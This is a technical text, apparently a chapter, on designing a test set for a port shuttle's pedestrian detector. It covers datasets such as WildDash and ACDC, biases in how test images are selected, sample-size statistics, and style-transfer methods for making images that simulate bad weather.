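$$\text{impact} = 1-\frac{\min(s_{\text{low}},\, s_{\text{high}})}{\max(s_{\text{none}},\, s_{\text{low}})}$$

The formula printed in the paper swaps "none" and "high", but the published values follow the version above. For glare, the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. The result can never be negative because the score at grade "low" appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so chance differences look like damage. Road covering has an impact of 0.08 in the first version, although the network did best on the most heavily covered roads. Comparing "none" with "high" directly and keeping the sign is safer.

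Zendel's team also trained the second network further on a mixture that included 3,618 WildDash images. Its loss in fog, rain and snow fell from 30.0% to 14.8%, and its loss on covered roads from 46.6% to 21.0%. The loss from a dirty windscreen barely changed, from 28.7% to 26.3%, perhaps because dirt removes information that training cannot restore. If salt on the shuttle's lens does the same, a wiper may help more than new training images. Once the developers have trained on images of a situation, they have to grade its distance from the training data again.

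### Images on which the system should report a fault

Some WildDash images are negative test cases, on which a system should fail in a defined way. The first version has 15, including an upside-down street, a close-up of a white wall, sensor noise and an aquarium, and the second has 144. Ordinary scoring encourages guessing on such images because it never counts an empty answer as correct. WildDash therefore counts pixels as correct if the network marks them as invalid. Where a sensible label exists, as in the upside-down street, it accepts that label too.

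An aquarium image is of little use for testing the shuttle. The shuttle's negative cases should be faults that will occur at the port. These could include the ice-covered lens, a glove left over the camera or an image that arrives half black. A pedestrian detector also cannot mark pixels as invalid. If ice covers the lens, the detector returns no boxes, as it would for an empty quay, so a blocked camera would pass the test for false alarms. The specification therefore has to require a separate fault signal and set a time limit for it.

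### ACDC: the same streets in good and bad conditions

To build *ACDC*, a collection of road scenes in bad conditions, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland in fog, rain and snow and at night. They also recorded each route on a clear day. Software then matched the two drives by GPS position, never moving backwards in time, so that it would not confuse two passes through the same place on a route with a loop. The researchers kept only stretches where the condition was intense, and from these they chose 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

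Annotators labelled each image in two stages. They first worked from the image alone and left blank any pixel they could not label with certainty. They then looked at the clear-day image and at the video from the bad-weather drive, filled in what they could and corrected mistakes. A separate mask marks the pixels whose label changed between the stages. In one snowy image, the clear-day view showed that an unlabelled patch was road. The work took 3.3 hours per image, much longer than drawing boxes around pedestrians, and more than 13,000 hours in total.

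The clear-day image helps the shuttle's annotators label fixed objects, such as a kerb under snow, but not pedestrians, who will have moved. To label a worker hidden by glare, the annotators can use the frames just before and after, data from the laser scanner, or the marked spot where a volunteer stood.

Networks trained on Cityscapes, which consists mainly of clear daytime scenes, did badly on ACDC:

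| Network and training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes itself. When trained on Cityscapes, it was the worst of the three networks in every condition, but when trained on ACDC, it was the best. The average over all classes can also hide poor results on the classes that matter most for the shuttle. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition, the average was lower at night (59.2) than in fog (68.7), but the score for people was lower in fog (53.5) than at night (67.4). They attribute the lower score in fog to low contrast combined with the small size of distant people.

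As in the comparison of five detectors in bad weather, other differences may explain part of the drop from 80.4. ACDC used another camera, and its clear-day images can't be used to measure the effect of such differences because they have no labels. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and on clear days, so the glass may account for part of the difference. Each drive had only one bad condition, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out rain at night, which is common at the port.

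### Images that a network helped to choose

Running an existing detector and keeping the images on which it fails is a quick way to collect difficult images, but it makes that detector look worse than equally good ones. Suppose the shuttle's current network misses 20 of 100 pedestrians, and a new network also misses 20, including 12 of the same people. On a test set made up of the current network's 20 misses, the current network misses 100% and the new one 60%. A test set may be biased in this way if the network used to select the images does far worse on it than similar networks.

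Searches can also miss the hardest images. Waymo's search rules rely on automatic object detection, so if the detector misses a worker in the glare, a rule that looks for pedestrians will not find the scene. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a clip only if something unusual made the vehicle change its behaviour, for example by braking. This rule excludes clips in which an automated vehicle fails to notice someone and drives on. In the same project, a language model scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, and experts confirmed 81.72% of the clips that scored 5 or more. They did not check the lower-scoring clips, so the figure does not show how many difficult clips the model scored too low.

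Zendel's team measured this kind of omission for glare. They trained networks to recognise the WildDash hazards, which cut the effort of searching for several hazards, including glare, to about a tenth. But the network classed 27 of 90 severely overexposed frames as having no overexposure.

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by having annotators search each of 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, including forklifts, pallet trucks, people on loading areas, fog and snow. The work took eight months, with more than a minute per image on average and at least two reviews of each, and produced 513,265 bounding boxes. Thirty of the 90 classes appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images outside the test set.

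The shuttle's team can't look at every frame, but it can have people check every frame in a random sample and see which situations the automatic search missed there. If the team records how it found each image, it can also compare a detector's scores between search methods. If the detector does much better on automatically found images than on hand-found ones, the automatically found images were probably too easy a test.

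### A hazard that always comes with one place or camera

In the northern winter, the low sun is always roughly in the south. If only one quay runs that way, every low-sun image will show the same warehouse, and the detector may fail because of the warehouse rather than the glare. The comparison images can reveal this. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the training city, 25% on the wet quay against the low sun, and 18% on the same wet quay when a cloud covers the sun. The glare then accounts for only 7 of the 20 extra percentage points. The rest comes from the quay, the wet ground or the people who work there.

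Comparison images from one quay still cannot show how well the detector works in glare elsewhere. The team should photograph the entry in several places, and with more than one camera if the shuttles use different ones. The pavement videos from Nicosia carry a similar risk, because a network can learn to recognise the streets instead of the obstacle if all the videos of one kind of obstacle come from two streets.

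### Labels that annotators cannot settle

Many projects discard images that annotators cannot agree on. Huang and colleagues exclude cases that remain ambiguous after review, and the benchmark of 1,709 clips includes a situation only if viewers can identify it unambiguously from 16 frames. This keeps the labels clean but removes many of the hardest images. A team can detect the problem by comparing the percentage of images discarded at each severity grade. If it discards 2% of the images with mild glare and 30% of those with severe glare, the score for severe glare is too high.

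The two-stage method from ACDC is a better solution. If other evidence proves that a worker is there, the image keeps its label and gets the grade "hidden". The team then reports the miss rate both with and without the hidden pedestrians. The rate without them measures how well the detector uses what the image shows. The rate with them is the one that matters to the workers, and a large gap between the two suggests that the shuttle needs another sensor or a sunshade. If no evidence shows whether a worker is there, the annotators should mark the area so that a predicted box there counts neither as correct nor as a false alarm.

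Ideally, the network's confidence would be low wherever people cannot see clearly. Sakaridis and colleagues tested this with a score that rewards low confidence on the masked pixels and high confidence elsewhere. All three networks they tried scored lower overall with their own confidence values than with full confidence at every pixel.

### Leakage into training

Test images can leak into training when both sets show the same places, which gave the driving planners on NAVSIM several extra points. Wang and colleagues randomly split each of their day and night sequences into training and test images. Their car drove at about 14 km/h and took ten images a second by day, or roughly one every 40 cm, so a test image may have been taken within a metre of a training image. In ACDC, by contrast, training and test images come from separate areas, whatever the weather.

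The shuttle's team should assign all images from a given day, place or volunteer to either training or testing. If a volunteer poses for both, that person may be the only one in the images who wears a survival suit, and the network could pass the test by recognising the person instead of the suit. The similarity search from the coverage check can find remaining duplicates. A suspiciously small gap between training and test scores also suggests that the two sets overlap.

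Public images carry an extra risk, because web pretraining may have included them. Embacher and colleagues kept each source dataset's original split into training and test images and hold the test labels on a private server, so nobody can train on those labels, but the images are public. New photographs from the port are the safest choice. They too lose their value as a test once the developers use the failures to retrain the network, so the team should keep some back for the next version.

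### Situations that nobody could photograph

Some entries will still have no images in spring. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), which presents a dataset of traffic accidents, notes that accidents and near misses endanger lives and are hard to stage or to capture in ordinary traffic. A volunteer should not run in front of the shuttle in blinding sun, but a dummy on a rail can be used instead, provided that in good light the detector finds it about as often as it finds real people. If the detector rarely recognises the dummy even in good light, a miss in the glare is weak evidence that the sun was the cause.

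Simulation can show dangerous events safely, but *ExceptionDrive* (2026) points out that simulated images differ from real ones. Some situations are also hard to simulate. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) listed about 80 rare situations but kept just over 50, because the rest were hard to create in its simulator. The dropped situations were mainly ones that depend on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, and most of the shuttle's list consists of such situations.

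Zendel's team found no public video with strong lens distortion for the second WildDash. The team had artificially distorted a few frames in the first version but decided not to do so again, to keep the collection real. The shuttle's team can also create missing images artificially, but it should keep them apart from the photographs and score them separately. An entry with neither kind of image stays in the results table, marked "no images", because a reader who finds no row for it may assume the detector passed.

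## How many images each situation needs

The specification for the low-sun entry describes which images to gather, but not how many. The number depends on what the operator wants to know, such as how high the miss rate in low sun could be or whether it is higher than in ordinary light. The team answers both questions by counting missed pedestrians, and in a small set of images that count can be far off by chance.

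### The interval around a miss rate

If each image shows one pedestrian and the detector misses 2 of 20, the best estimate of its miss rate is 10%, but a detector with a true miss rate of 4% or 25% could also miss 2 of 20. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated so that about 95 in 100 repetitions of the test would produce a range containing it.

The textbook formula for this interval works badly on small sets. After 20 images without a miss, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if 20 photographs had proved the detector perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests of language models, for which the statistics are the same. With 100 questions per test, the supposed 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval. The formula in *Maintaining Benchmarks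 Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the measured rate, and in terms of counts it becomes

$$\frac{k+z^2/2\;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of misses, $n$ is the number of images, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the detector misses 10% of the pedestrians, the intervals are:

| Images | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% |
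| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 500 | 50 | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 8.8% to 11.4% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a miss rate takes about four times as many images. The pilot of twenty images per entry can therefore help decide which entries to work on first, but it gives only a very rough estimate of each entry's miss rate.

### When the detector misses nobody

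If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three. After 300 independent images without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent images without a miss.

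Each miss increases the number of images needed. For a bound of 1% on the miss rate, the exact minimum is 299 images with no misses, 473 with one and 628 with two. The team should fix the number of images in advance, because adding images until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

Given these numbers, no hand-labelled test set could be large enough to verify the failure rates in safety standards. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculated that a test for better-than-human driving would need 36.9 billion frames even in its best scenario. A few hundred images can still reveal a serious weakness, which is the main purpose of the shuttle's test set.

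### Noticing a rise in missed pedestrians

Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 10% in low sun. The number of images needed to notice this depends on two kinds of error. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, usually set at 5%. Power is the chance of noticing a real difference of the stated size, usually set at 80%. For two separate sets of $n$ images each, *Statistical primer* gives the standard approximation:

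$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, each set needs about 435 images. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses the same percentages for repeat operations on broken ankles and gets 433 patients per group. The small difference comes from rounding.

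| Miss rate in ordinary light | Miss rate in low sun | Images in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 5% | 25% | 49 |

A team can detect a large effect with few images but may need many to separate its causes. In the earlier example from the quay, the detector missed 25% of pedestrians against the low sun and 18% when a cloud covered the sun. The team would need about 540 images of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming that the glare makes a difference.

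### What matched images save

Some pedestrians are hard to detect in any light because they are small, half hidden or wearing clothes that blend into the background. If the glare images and the reference images show different people, one set may contain more of these pedestrians by chance. Matched reference images remove this source of error because each pedestrian appears once with glare and once without it.

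In a matched comparison, only the pairs with different results provide evidence of a difference. The McNemar test compares how many pedestrians the detector misses only in the glare with how many it misses only in the reference image. The required number of pairs depends on the difference $d$ between the miss rates and the share $\psi$ of pairs with different results. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used this formula to plan a comparison of two screening tests on the same patients:

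$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose the detector misses 4% of pedestrians in both images, 6% only in the glare image and 1% only in the reference image. The miss rates are again 10% and 5%, but $\psi$ is 7%, so the team needs only 218 pairs, or 436 images, compared with 870 images for two separate sets.

The saving depends on how closely the results within each pair agree. If every pedestrian missed in the reference image is also missed in the glare, $\psi$ is 5% and 155 pairs are enough. If the results within a pair are unrelated, $\psi$ is 14% and the team needs 438 pairs, so matching saves nothing. A pilot can show which case is closer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free" when two models answer the same questions, but the shuttle's team has to photograph each scene twice to get it.

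### Why 600 video frames may be worth 57 images

All these numbers assume that the images are independent, but successive video frames are not. *Pack and Detect* (2018) reports that in 555 videos, the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4% on average from one frame to the next.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for groups of equal size:

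$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of frames per clip. The intracluster correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between clips rather than within them. It is 0 if frames from the same clip are no more alike than frames from different clips, and 1 if the detector gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong.

Suppose a test set has 600 frames from 30 clips of 20 frames each, with a within-clip correlation of $\rho$ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 600 frames give as much information as 600 / 10.5, or about 57, independent images. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 60 frames, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 4.6% to 20.5%. Treating the frames as independent would give 7.8% to 12.7%.

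Longer clips hardly help. With $\rho$ = 0.5, a clip of any length is worth at most two independent images. Even a tiny correlation matters in long clips. For $\rho$ = 0.01 and 1,000 observations per group, *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives a standard error 3.3 times as large as for independent observations. At ten images a second, the shuttle records 1,000 frames in less than two minutes.

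Counting whole recordings instead of frames can make most conclusive results inconclusive. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied networks that detect cars in laser-scanner data and reject uncertain detections. They chose the rejection threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the share of wrong detections among those accepted stayed within a limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 were conclusive when they counted frames, but only 5 were when they counted whole recordings, and those 5 all used the most lenient limit, 10%. For a limit of 1%, their method needs at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

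The team can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot or avoid needing it by resampling. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) drew 150 scenes at random from the 150 in nuScenes, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score with all the frames of each drawn scene. It did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness test for robot control, resampled its 40 tasks in the same way, which made the interval for 168,000 trials about twelve times wider.

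Resampling is unreliable with a handful of clips, and it fails if the detector misses nobody, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero. The pilot formula for $\rho$ also needs some misses, so counting clips is safest when there are none. Thirty clips without a miss give an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of clips in which the detector misses someone, not the 0.5% that the rule of three gives for 600 frames.

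The number of separate days also matters, as in the coverage table. If all 30 clips come from three mornings, the team has little evidence about the rest of the winter.

### Testing sixty situations at once

If the team tests all sixty entries at the 5% significance level and none of them affects the detector, about three will still appear to affect it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false result is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

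The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the sixty tests then uses a level of 0.083%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With this correction, each set needs about 970 images instead of 435 to notice a rise from 5% to 10%.

Holm's method gives the same protection with fewer missed effects. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no real effect. The method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/60, the next smallest with 5%/59 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every comparison, including those that a researcher might prefer not to report.

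When the team is looking for weaknesses, the lenient method is the better choice, because a false alarm means another day of photography, while a missed effect may leave a worker in danger. The team should then test the flagged situations on new images and report the miss rate from those images, since the situation that looks worst out of sixty probably looks that bad partly by chance.

A safety claim that covers several situations can require more images of each. Suppose the operator will run the shuttle in every situation that passes its test, and wants 95% confidence that none of these has a miss rate above 1%. Patel and Jung point out that an argument relying on several results has to divide the error probability among them. With sixty situations, each then needs 706 images without a miss instead of 299. If the shuttle runs only when all sixty pass, 299 images each are enough, because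 a situation with a miss rate above 1% would have to pass its own test by chance before the shuttle could run.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With 1,800 independent images, the team could photograph six situations 300 times each or all sixty 30 times each. The narrow plan can give a bound of 1% on the miss rate for six situations but leaves 54 untested. The broad plan can give a bound no better than 9.5% for each situation, but 30 images are very likely to expose a serious weakness. If the true miss rate is 20%, the chance of seeing at least one miss is 99.9%, and at 5% it is still 79%. It therefore makes sense to start broadly and spend the remaining budget on situations where more images could change a decision.

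Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that a pooled score can hide poor performance in a rare situation. Their detector found 65% of 24,650 people in a set of street images, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. They recommend improving the detector where it is clearly poor, and gathering more images where its results look adequate but rest on few examples. They classed the fog as needing more testing. However, if the results for the 22 people are independent, the Wilson interval for 5 of 22 is 10% to 43%, already well below 65%.

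A statistical rule called Neyman allocation divides a budget so as to estimate the overall average as precisely as possible. It gives each situation a number of images proportional to its share of all cases multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which for a miss rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If images differ in cost, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, divide this by the square root of the cost per image. For 1,200 images and three invented situations, the rule gives:

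| Situation | Share of cases | Expected miss rate | Neyman | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 70% | 5% | 672 | 400 |
| Low sun | 25% | 20% | 440 | 400 |
| Survival suit | 5% | 20% | 88 | 400 |

Neyman allocation gives an estimate of the overall miss rate that is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for equal division. For workers in survival suits, the margin is about 8 points with Neyman allocation and 4 with equal division. Equal division is better for the shuttle because it halves the uncertainty for these workers and makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise.

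The rule is also risky after a small pilot. If the true miss rate is 5%, a pilot of 20 images has a 36% chance of containing no misses. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule assigns no more images to that situation. For this reason, simple versions of the rule sometimes had more than ten times the error of the ideal allocation in tests by Morikawa and colleagues. Their method accounts for the pilot's uncertainty, but a fixed minimum number of images for every situation is easier to explain to an assessor.

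The time budget has to cover recording as well as labelling. Suppose each clip takes 20 minutes to record and each frame takes one minute to label. In 20 hours, the team can produce 30 clips with 20 labelled frames each, equivalent to 57 independent images if $\rho$ is 0.5. In the same time, it can produce 50 clips with four widely spaced labelled frames each, equivalent to at least 80 independent images.

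### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval covers only the error from having a limited sample of the specified situation. It assumes that the items were drawn at random from a much larger population, as Miller explains for test questions. A camera crew that picks its own mornings, quays and angles does not draw at random. If it prefers dramatic glare, the measured miss rate will be too high, and if it avoids busy quays where workers partly hide one another, the rate will probably be too low. Taking more images in the same way narrows the interval but does not correct this bias.

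The team can reduce this problem by listing all the suitable mornings and places, picking some at random, and then picking frames at random from the recordings instead of choosing the most striking ones. This works for ordinary traffic on the quay, but somebody still has to tell a volunteer in a survival suit where to pose.

The interval also does not account for wrong labels or misfiled images. With 300 images, three labelling errors can turn a perfect result into an apparent miss rate of 1%. Herd and colleagues imitated misfiling by moving results from clear days into two harder situations. This made the detector appear to do better in both, and the effect was larger for fog at dawn, which had only 22 results of its own. The smallest sets therefore need the most careful checks of labels and conditions.

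## How style transfer changes the look of an image and keeps its content

The shuttle's developers already have thousands of labelled images from forty clear days. Style transfer changes the appearance of such an image, for example by adding snow, and is meant to leave every object in place so that the existing bounding boxes still fit. The original then serves as a matched reference image, so the developers don't need to return to the quay. But restyling adds no new people or places, so restyled versions of thirty clips still count as only thirty clips.

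Recent work on driving images uses diffusion models and video world models. Methods from 2015 to 2017 are mostly of historical interest for this purpose, but they show more simply what "content" and "style" can mean inside a network and how a pedestrian can disappear during style transfer.

### Content as features, style as correlations

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) rendered a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of van Gogh, Munch and other painters. It used VGG, an existing network for recognising objects. Each VGG layer applies many filters to the image, and each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge in an early layer or a wheel in a later one. The responses of one filter at all positions form its feature map.

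Let $F_{ij}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ for the new image, and $P_{ij}$ the same for the photograph. The content loss compares the two in a fairly late layer:

$$L_{\text{content}}=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\left(F_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)^2$$

Responses in late layers depend on which objects the image contains and where they are, but very little on exact pixel values. Colours and fine textures can therefore change a lot while this loss stays small.

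For style, they calculated a Gram matrix in each of five layers, with one entry for every pair of filters:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

If one filter's responses at three positions are 1, 0 and 2, and another's are 3, 1 and 0, their entry in the matrix is 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters doesn't change the sum, so the matrix captures which patterns occur together but not where in the picture they occur. The style loss is the squared difference between the matrices of the new image and those of the painting.

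The algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce a weighted total:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\alpha L_{\text{content}}+\beta L_{\text{style}}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives the image more of the painting's style, until the photograph is barely recognisable. Gatys and colleagues note that content and style never separate completely, and that usually no image matches both perfectly.

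This has two drawbacks for a test set. Since the Gram matrix ignores position, a photograph of a snowy street supplies the texture of snow without restricting it to the ground, so snow can also appear on someone's coat. The content layer is also coarse because VGG halves the resolution three times before it. A pedestrian 24 pixels tall therefore covers only three rows of the feature map and contributes very little to the loss.

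### Adaptive instance normalisation

The search for the right pixels is slow because it begins again for every image. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced it with a single calculation on the feature maps, which they call channels. For each channel, $x$ stands for the responses to the content image and $y$ for the responses to the style image. The method subtracts the content mean $\mu(x)$, divides by the content's standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and then applies the deviation and mean of the style:

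$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

In a channel with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, a response of 6 lies one standard deviation above the mean, since (6 − 4) / 2 = 1. If the style has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the new value is 1 × 1 + 10 = 11. A response of 2 elsewhere in the same channel becomes 9. The stronger response is still stronger and in the same place, which preserves the layout, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 4 to 2.

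A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted feature maps back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained it once, on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, and it also worked with styles that were not in the training data. Processing an image 512 pixels wide took 0.065 seconds, compared with 46.75 seconds for the method of Gatys and colleagues on the same processor.

The method also has a strength setting, which controls how the original and adjusted feature maps are mixed before they reach the decoder. At a strength of 0.5, the response of 6 becomes 8.5 instead of 11. The shuttle's team could use this setting to make a graded series, although half the strength of a snow style does not correspond to half the snowfall. Strength 0 is a useful control because the image passes through the network without any change of style. If the detector misses more pedestrians in the resulting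 image than in the original photograph, the decoder has damaged their appearance. The method can also apply different styles to different regions, so the road could take its style from a snowy road while the pedestrians keep their own.

Restyled video can flicker because the method recalculates the content mean for each frame. When a white lorry drives into view, the mean of our channel might rise from 4 to 5. A response of 6 from an unchanged wall then becomes 10.5 instead of 11, so the restyled wall changes between frames. Huang and Belongie mention earlier work that improved restyled video by adding constraints between frames.

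The method's main limitation is that it changes only the mean and spread of each channel. It can make a street look paler, bluer and grainier, but it cannot add snow piled against a kerb.

### Two collections instead of one style picture

A single photograph is a poor definition of winter. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, learned the change from two collections, such as 1,273 summer and 854 winter photographs of Yosemite. The photographs did not have to show the same places. Their method, CycleGAN, trains four networks together. For the shuttle, they would be:

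- a generator $G$ that turns dry images into snowy ones
- a generator $F$ that turns snowy images into dry ones
- a discriminator that tries to tell real snowy images from the output of $G$
- a discriminator that tries to tell real dry images from the output of $F$

Each generator improves by producing images that its discriminator mistakes for real ones. This adversarial loss alone would not keep the content, because $G$ could turn every dry street into some other, perfectly convincing snowy street. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle loss. A dry image $x$ that goes through both generators should come back unchanged, and so should a snowy image $y$:

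$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\text{average of }\lvert F(G(x))-x\rvert+\text{average of }\lvert G(F(y))-y\rvert$$

CycleGAN's total loss is the two adversarial losses plus ten times the cycle loss. The network often succeeded in changing colours and textures but had little success in changing shapes. In one of its best-known failures, it was given a photograph of a man on a horse and put zebra stripes on both. The training pictures of horses and zebras had no riders.

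CycleGAN can also add or remove objects, because the adversarial loss favours images that resemble the target collection, including in how often each kind of object appears. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated this by training CycleGAN to convert one type of simulated brain scan into another. Half of the source scans showed tumours, and they varied the share in the target collection from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. The more tumours the target collection contained, the more often a separate classifier found one in the converted scans. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the printed examples also show tumours appearing and disappearing.

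The shuttle's team could easily repeat this mistake. If it photographs the snowy quay early in the morning, few of the pictures will contain people. A person in an image is then a clue that the image came from the generator, so the generator can do better by removing the person. Choosing two collections with similar numbers of people and vehicles, at similar distances, reduces this risk.

The cycle loss may fail to prevent such deletions. A pedestrian could vanish from the snowy image while the loss stays low if the first generator hides the information that the second needs to put the person back. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports this kind of hiding in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed a plain grey area there, yet the dots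 reappeared exactly when the second generator turned the map back into a photograph. The first generator had encoded them in a faint, fine-grained signal. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 was enough to disrupt the reconstruction almost completely, and so was JPEG compression.

The hidden signal may also disturb the network under test. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) removes it with a filter that keeps only coarse detail, which improved the results of a network later trained on the generated microscope images. On street scenes, such a filter might also remove snowflakes and distant people. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that CycleGAN already tends to neglect small features, and that retraining with identical settings changed the look of tumours considerably. Anyone who builds a test set with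 CycleGAN should keep the trained generator, because retraining it would produce a different test.

### Diffusion models and their guides

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images. In the variant called flow matching, training mixes each image value $z_0$ with a random value $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=t\,\epsilon+(1-t)\,z_0$$

The mixture is pure noise at $t=1$ and the original image at $t=0$. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference $\epsilon-z_0$. If the image value is 2 and the noise is −1, the halfway mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting −3 from the noise gives 2, the image value. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise. Its first prediction is rough, so it moves in small steps and predicts again after each one. A text prompt such as "a quay in heavy snow" influences every prediction.

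With a prompt alone, the model would invent its own quay. To keep the layout, developers also give it a guide, which software extracts from the original image. The common guides differ in what they preserve:

| Guide | Keeps in place | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edge map | Outlines, including painted lines | Colours, surfaces and light |
| Depth map | Shapes and distances | Colours, and flat things such as road markings |
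| Segmentation map | The area that each class covers | Clothing, posture, and how many people make up a group |

The last entry is a problem for the shuttle because three workers who stand close together form one "person" area in a map of classes. The model may fill this area with two people, which makes one of the three boxes wrong. A map that separates individuals avoids this. Also, if the model turns a dark coat pale when it adds snow, the detector may miss the wearer because of the coat, and the team will wrongly attribute the miss to the snow.

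In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing the weather in driving videos and found that models with geometric guides kept the coarse layout but could lose vehicle colours, road textures and distant details. Guides also carry traces of the original weather. Edges from a rainy image include the rain streaks, and a depth map from a dry street doesn't include the shape of a snowbank. A strict guide therefore protects the labels but limits how much the scene can change. To remove snow and puddles, Ning and colleagues deleted those areas from the edge and depth maps, then added a segmentation map to hold lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place.

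Newer image editors need no separate guide, because they take the photograph itself, including its colours, along with a written instruction. But the instruction does not guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same. *Test-Time Modification* (Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano, 2025) studied such editors on street scenes in the opposite direction, turning night and bad-weather images into clear daytime ones so that a network trained on clear days could interpret them. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) had already mentioned this use of style transfer.

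The wording of the instruction strongly affected the result. "Remove snow from the image" often failed to produce the desired edit. A longer prompt from a language model came closer, but the edit also deleted a car. The most successful prompt listed the weather effects to remove and included an instruction to preserve the position and scale of every object, the camera angle and the framing. Because the editor might still have added or removed something, Jadon and colleagues labelled every pixel by averaging the network's predictions for the edited and original images.

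The result also depends on the random noise that the edit starts from. Jadon and colleagues edited the same 50 night images ten times with one prompt. Across the ten versions, the scores of five networks had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. If the results of adding snow vary as much, one restyled version of each photograph is not enough to detect a small effect. The team should make several versions, record the random seed of each, and not choose the most attractive one.

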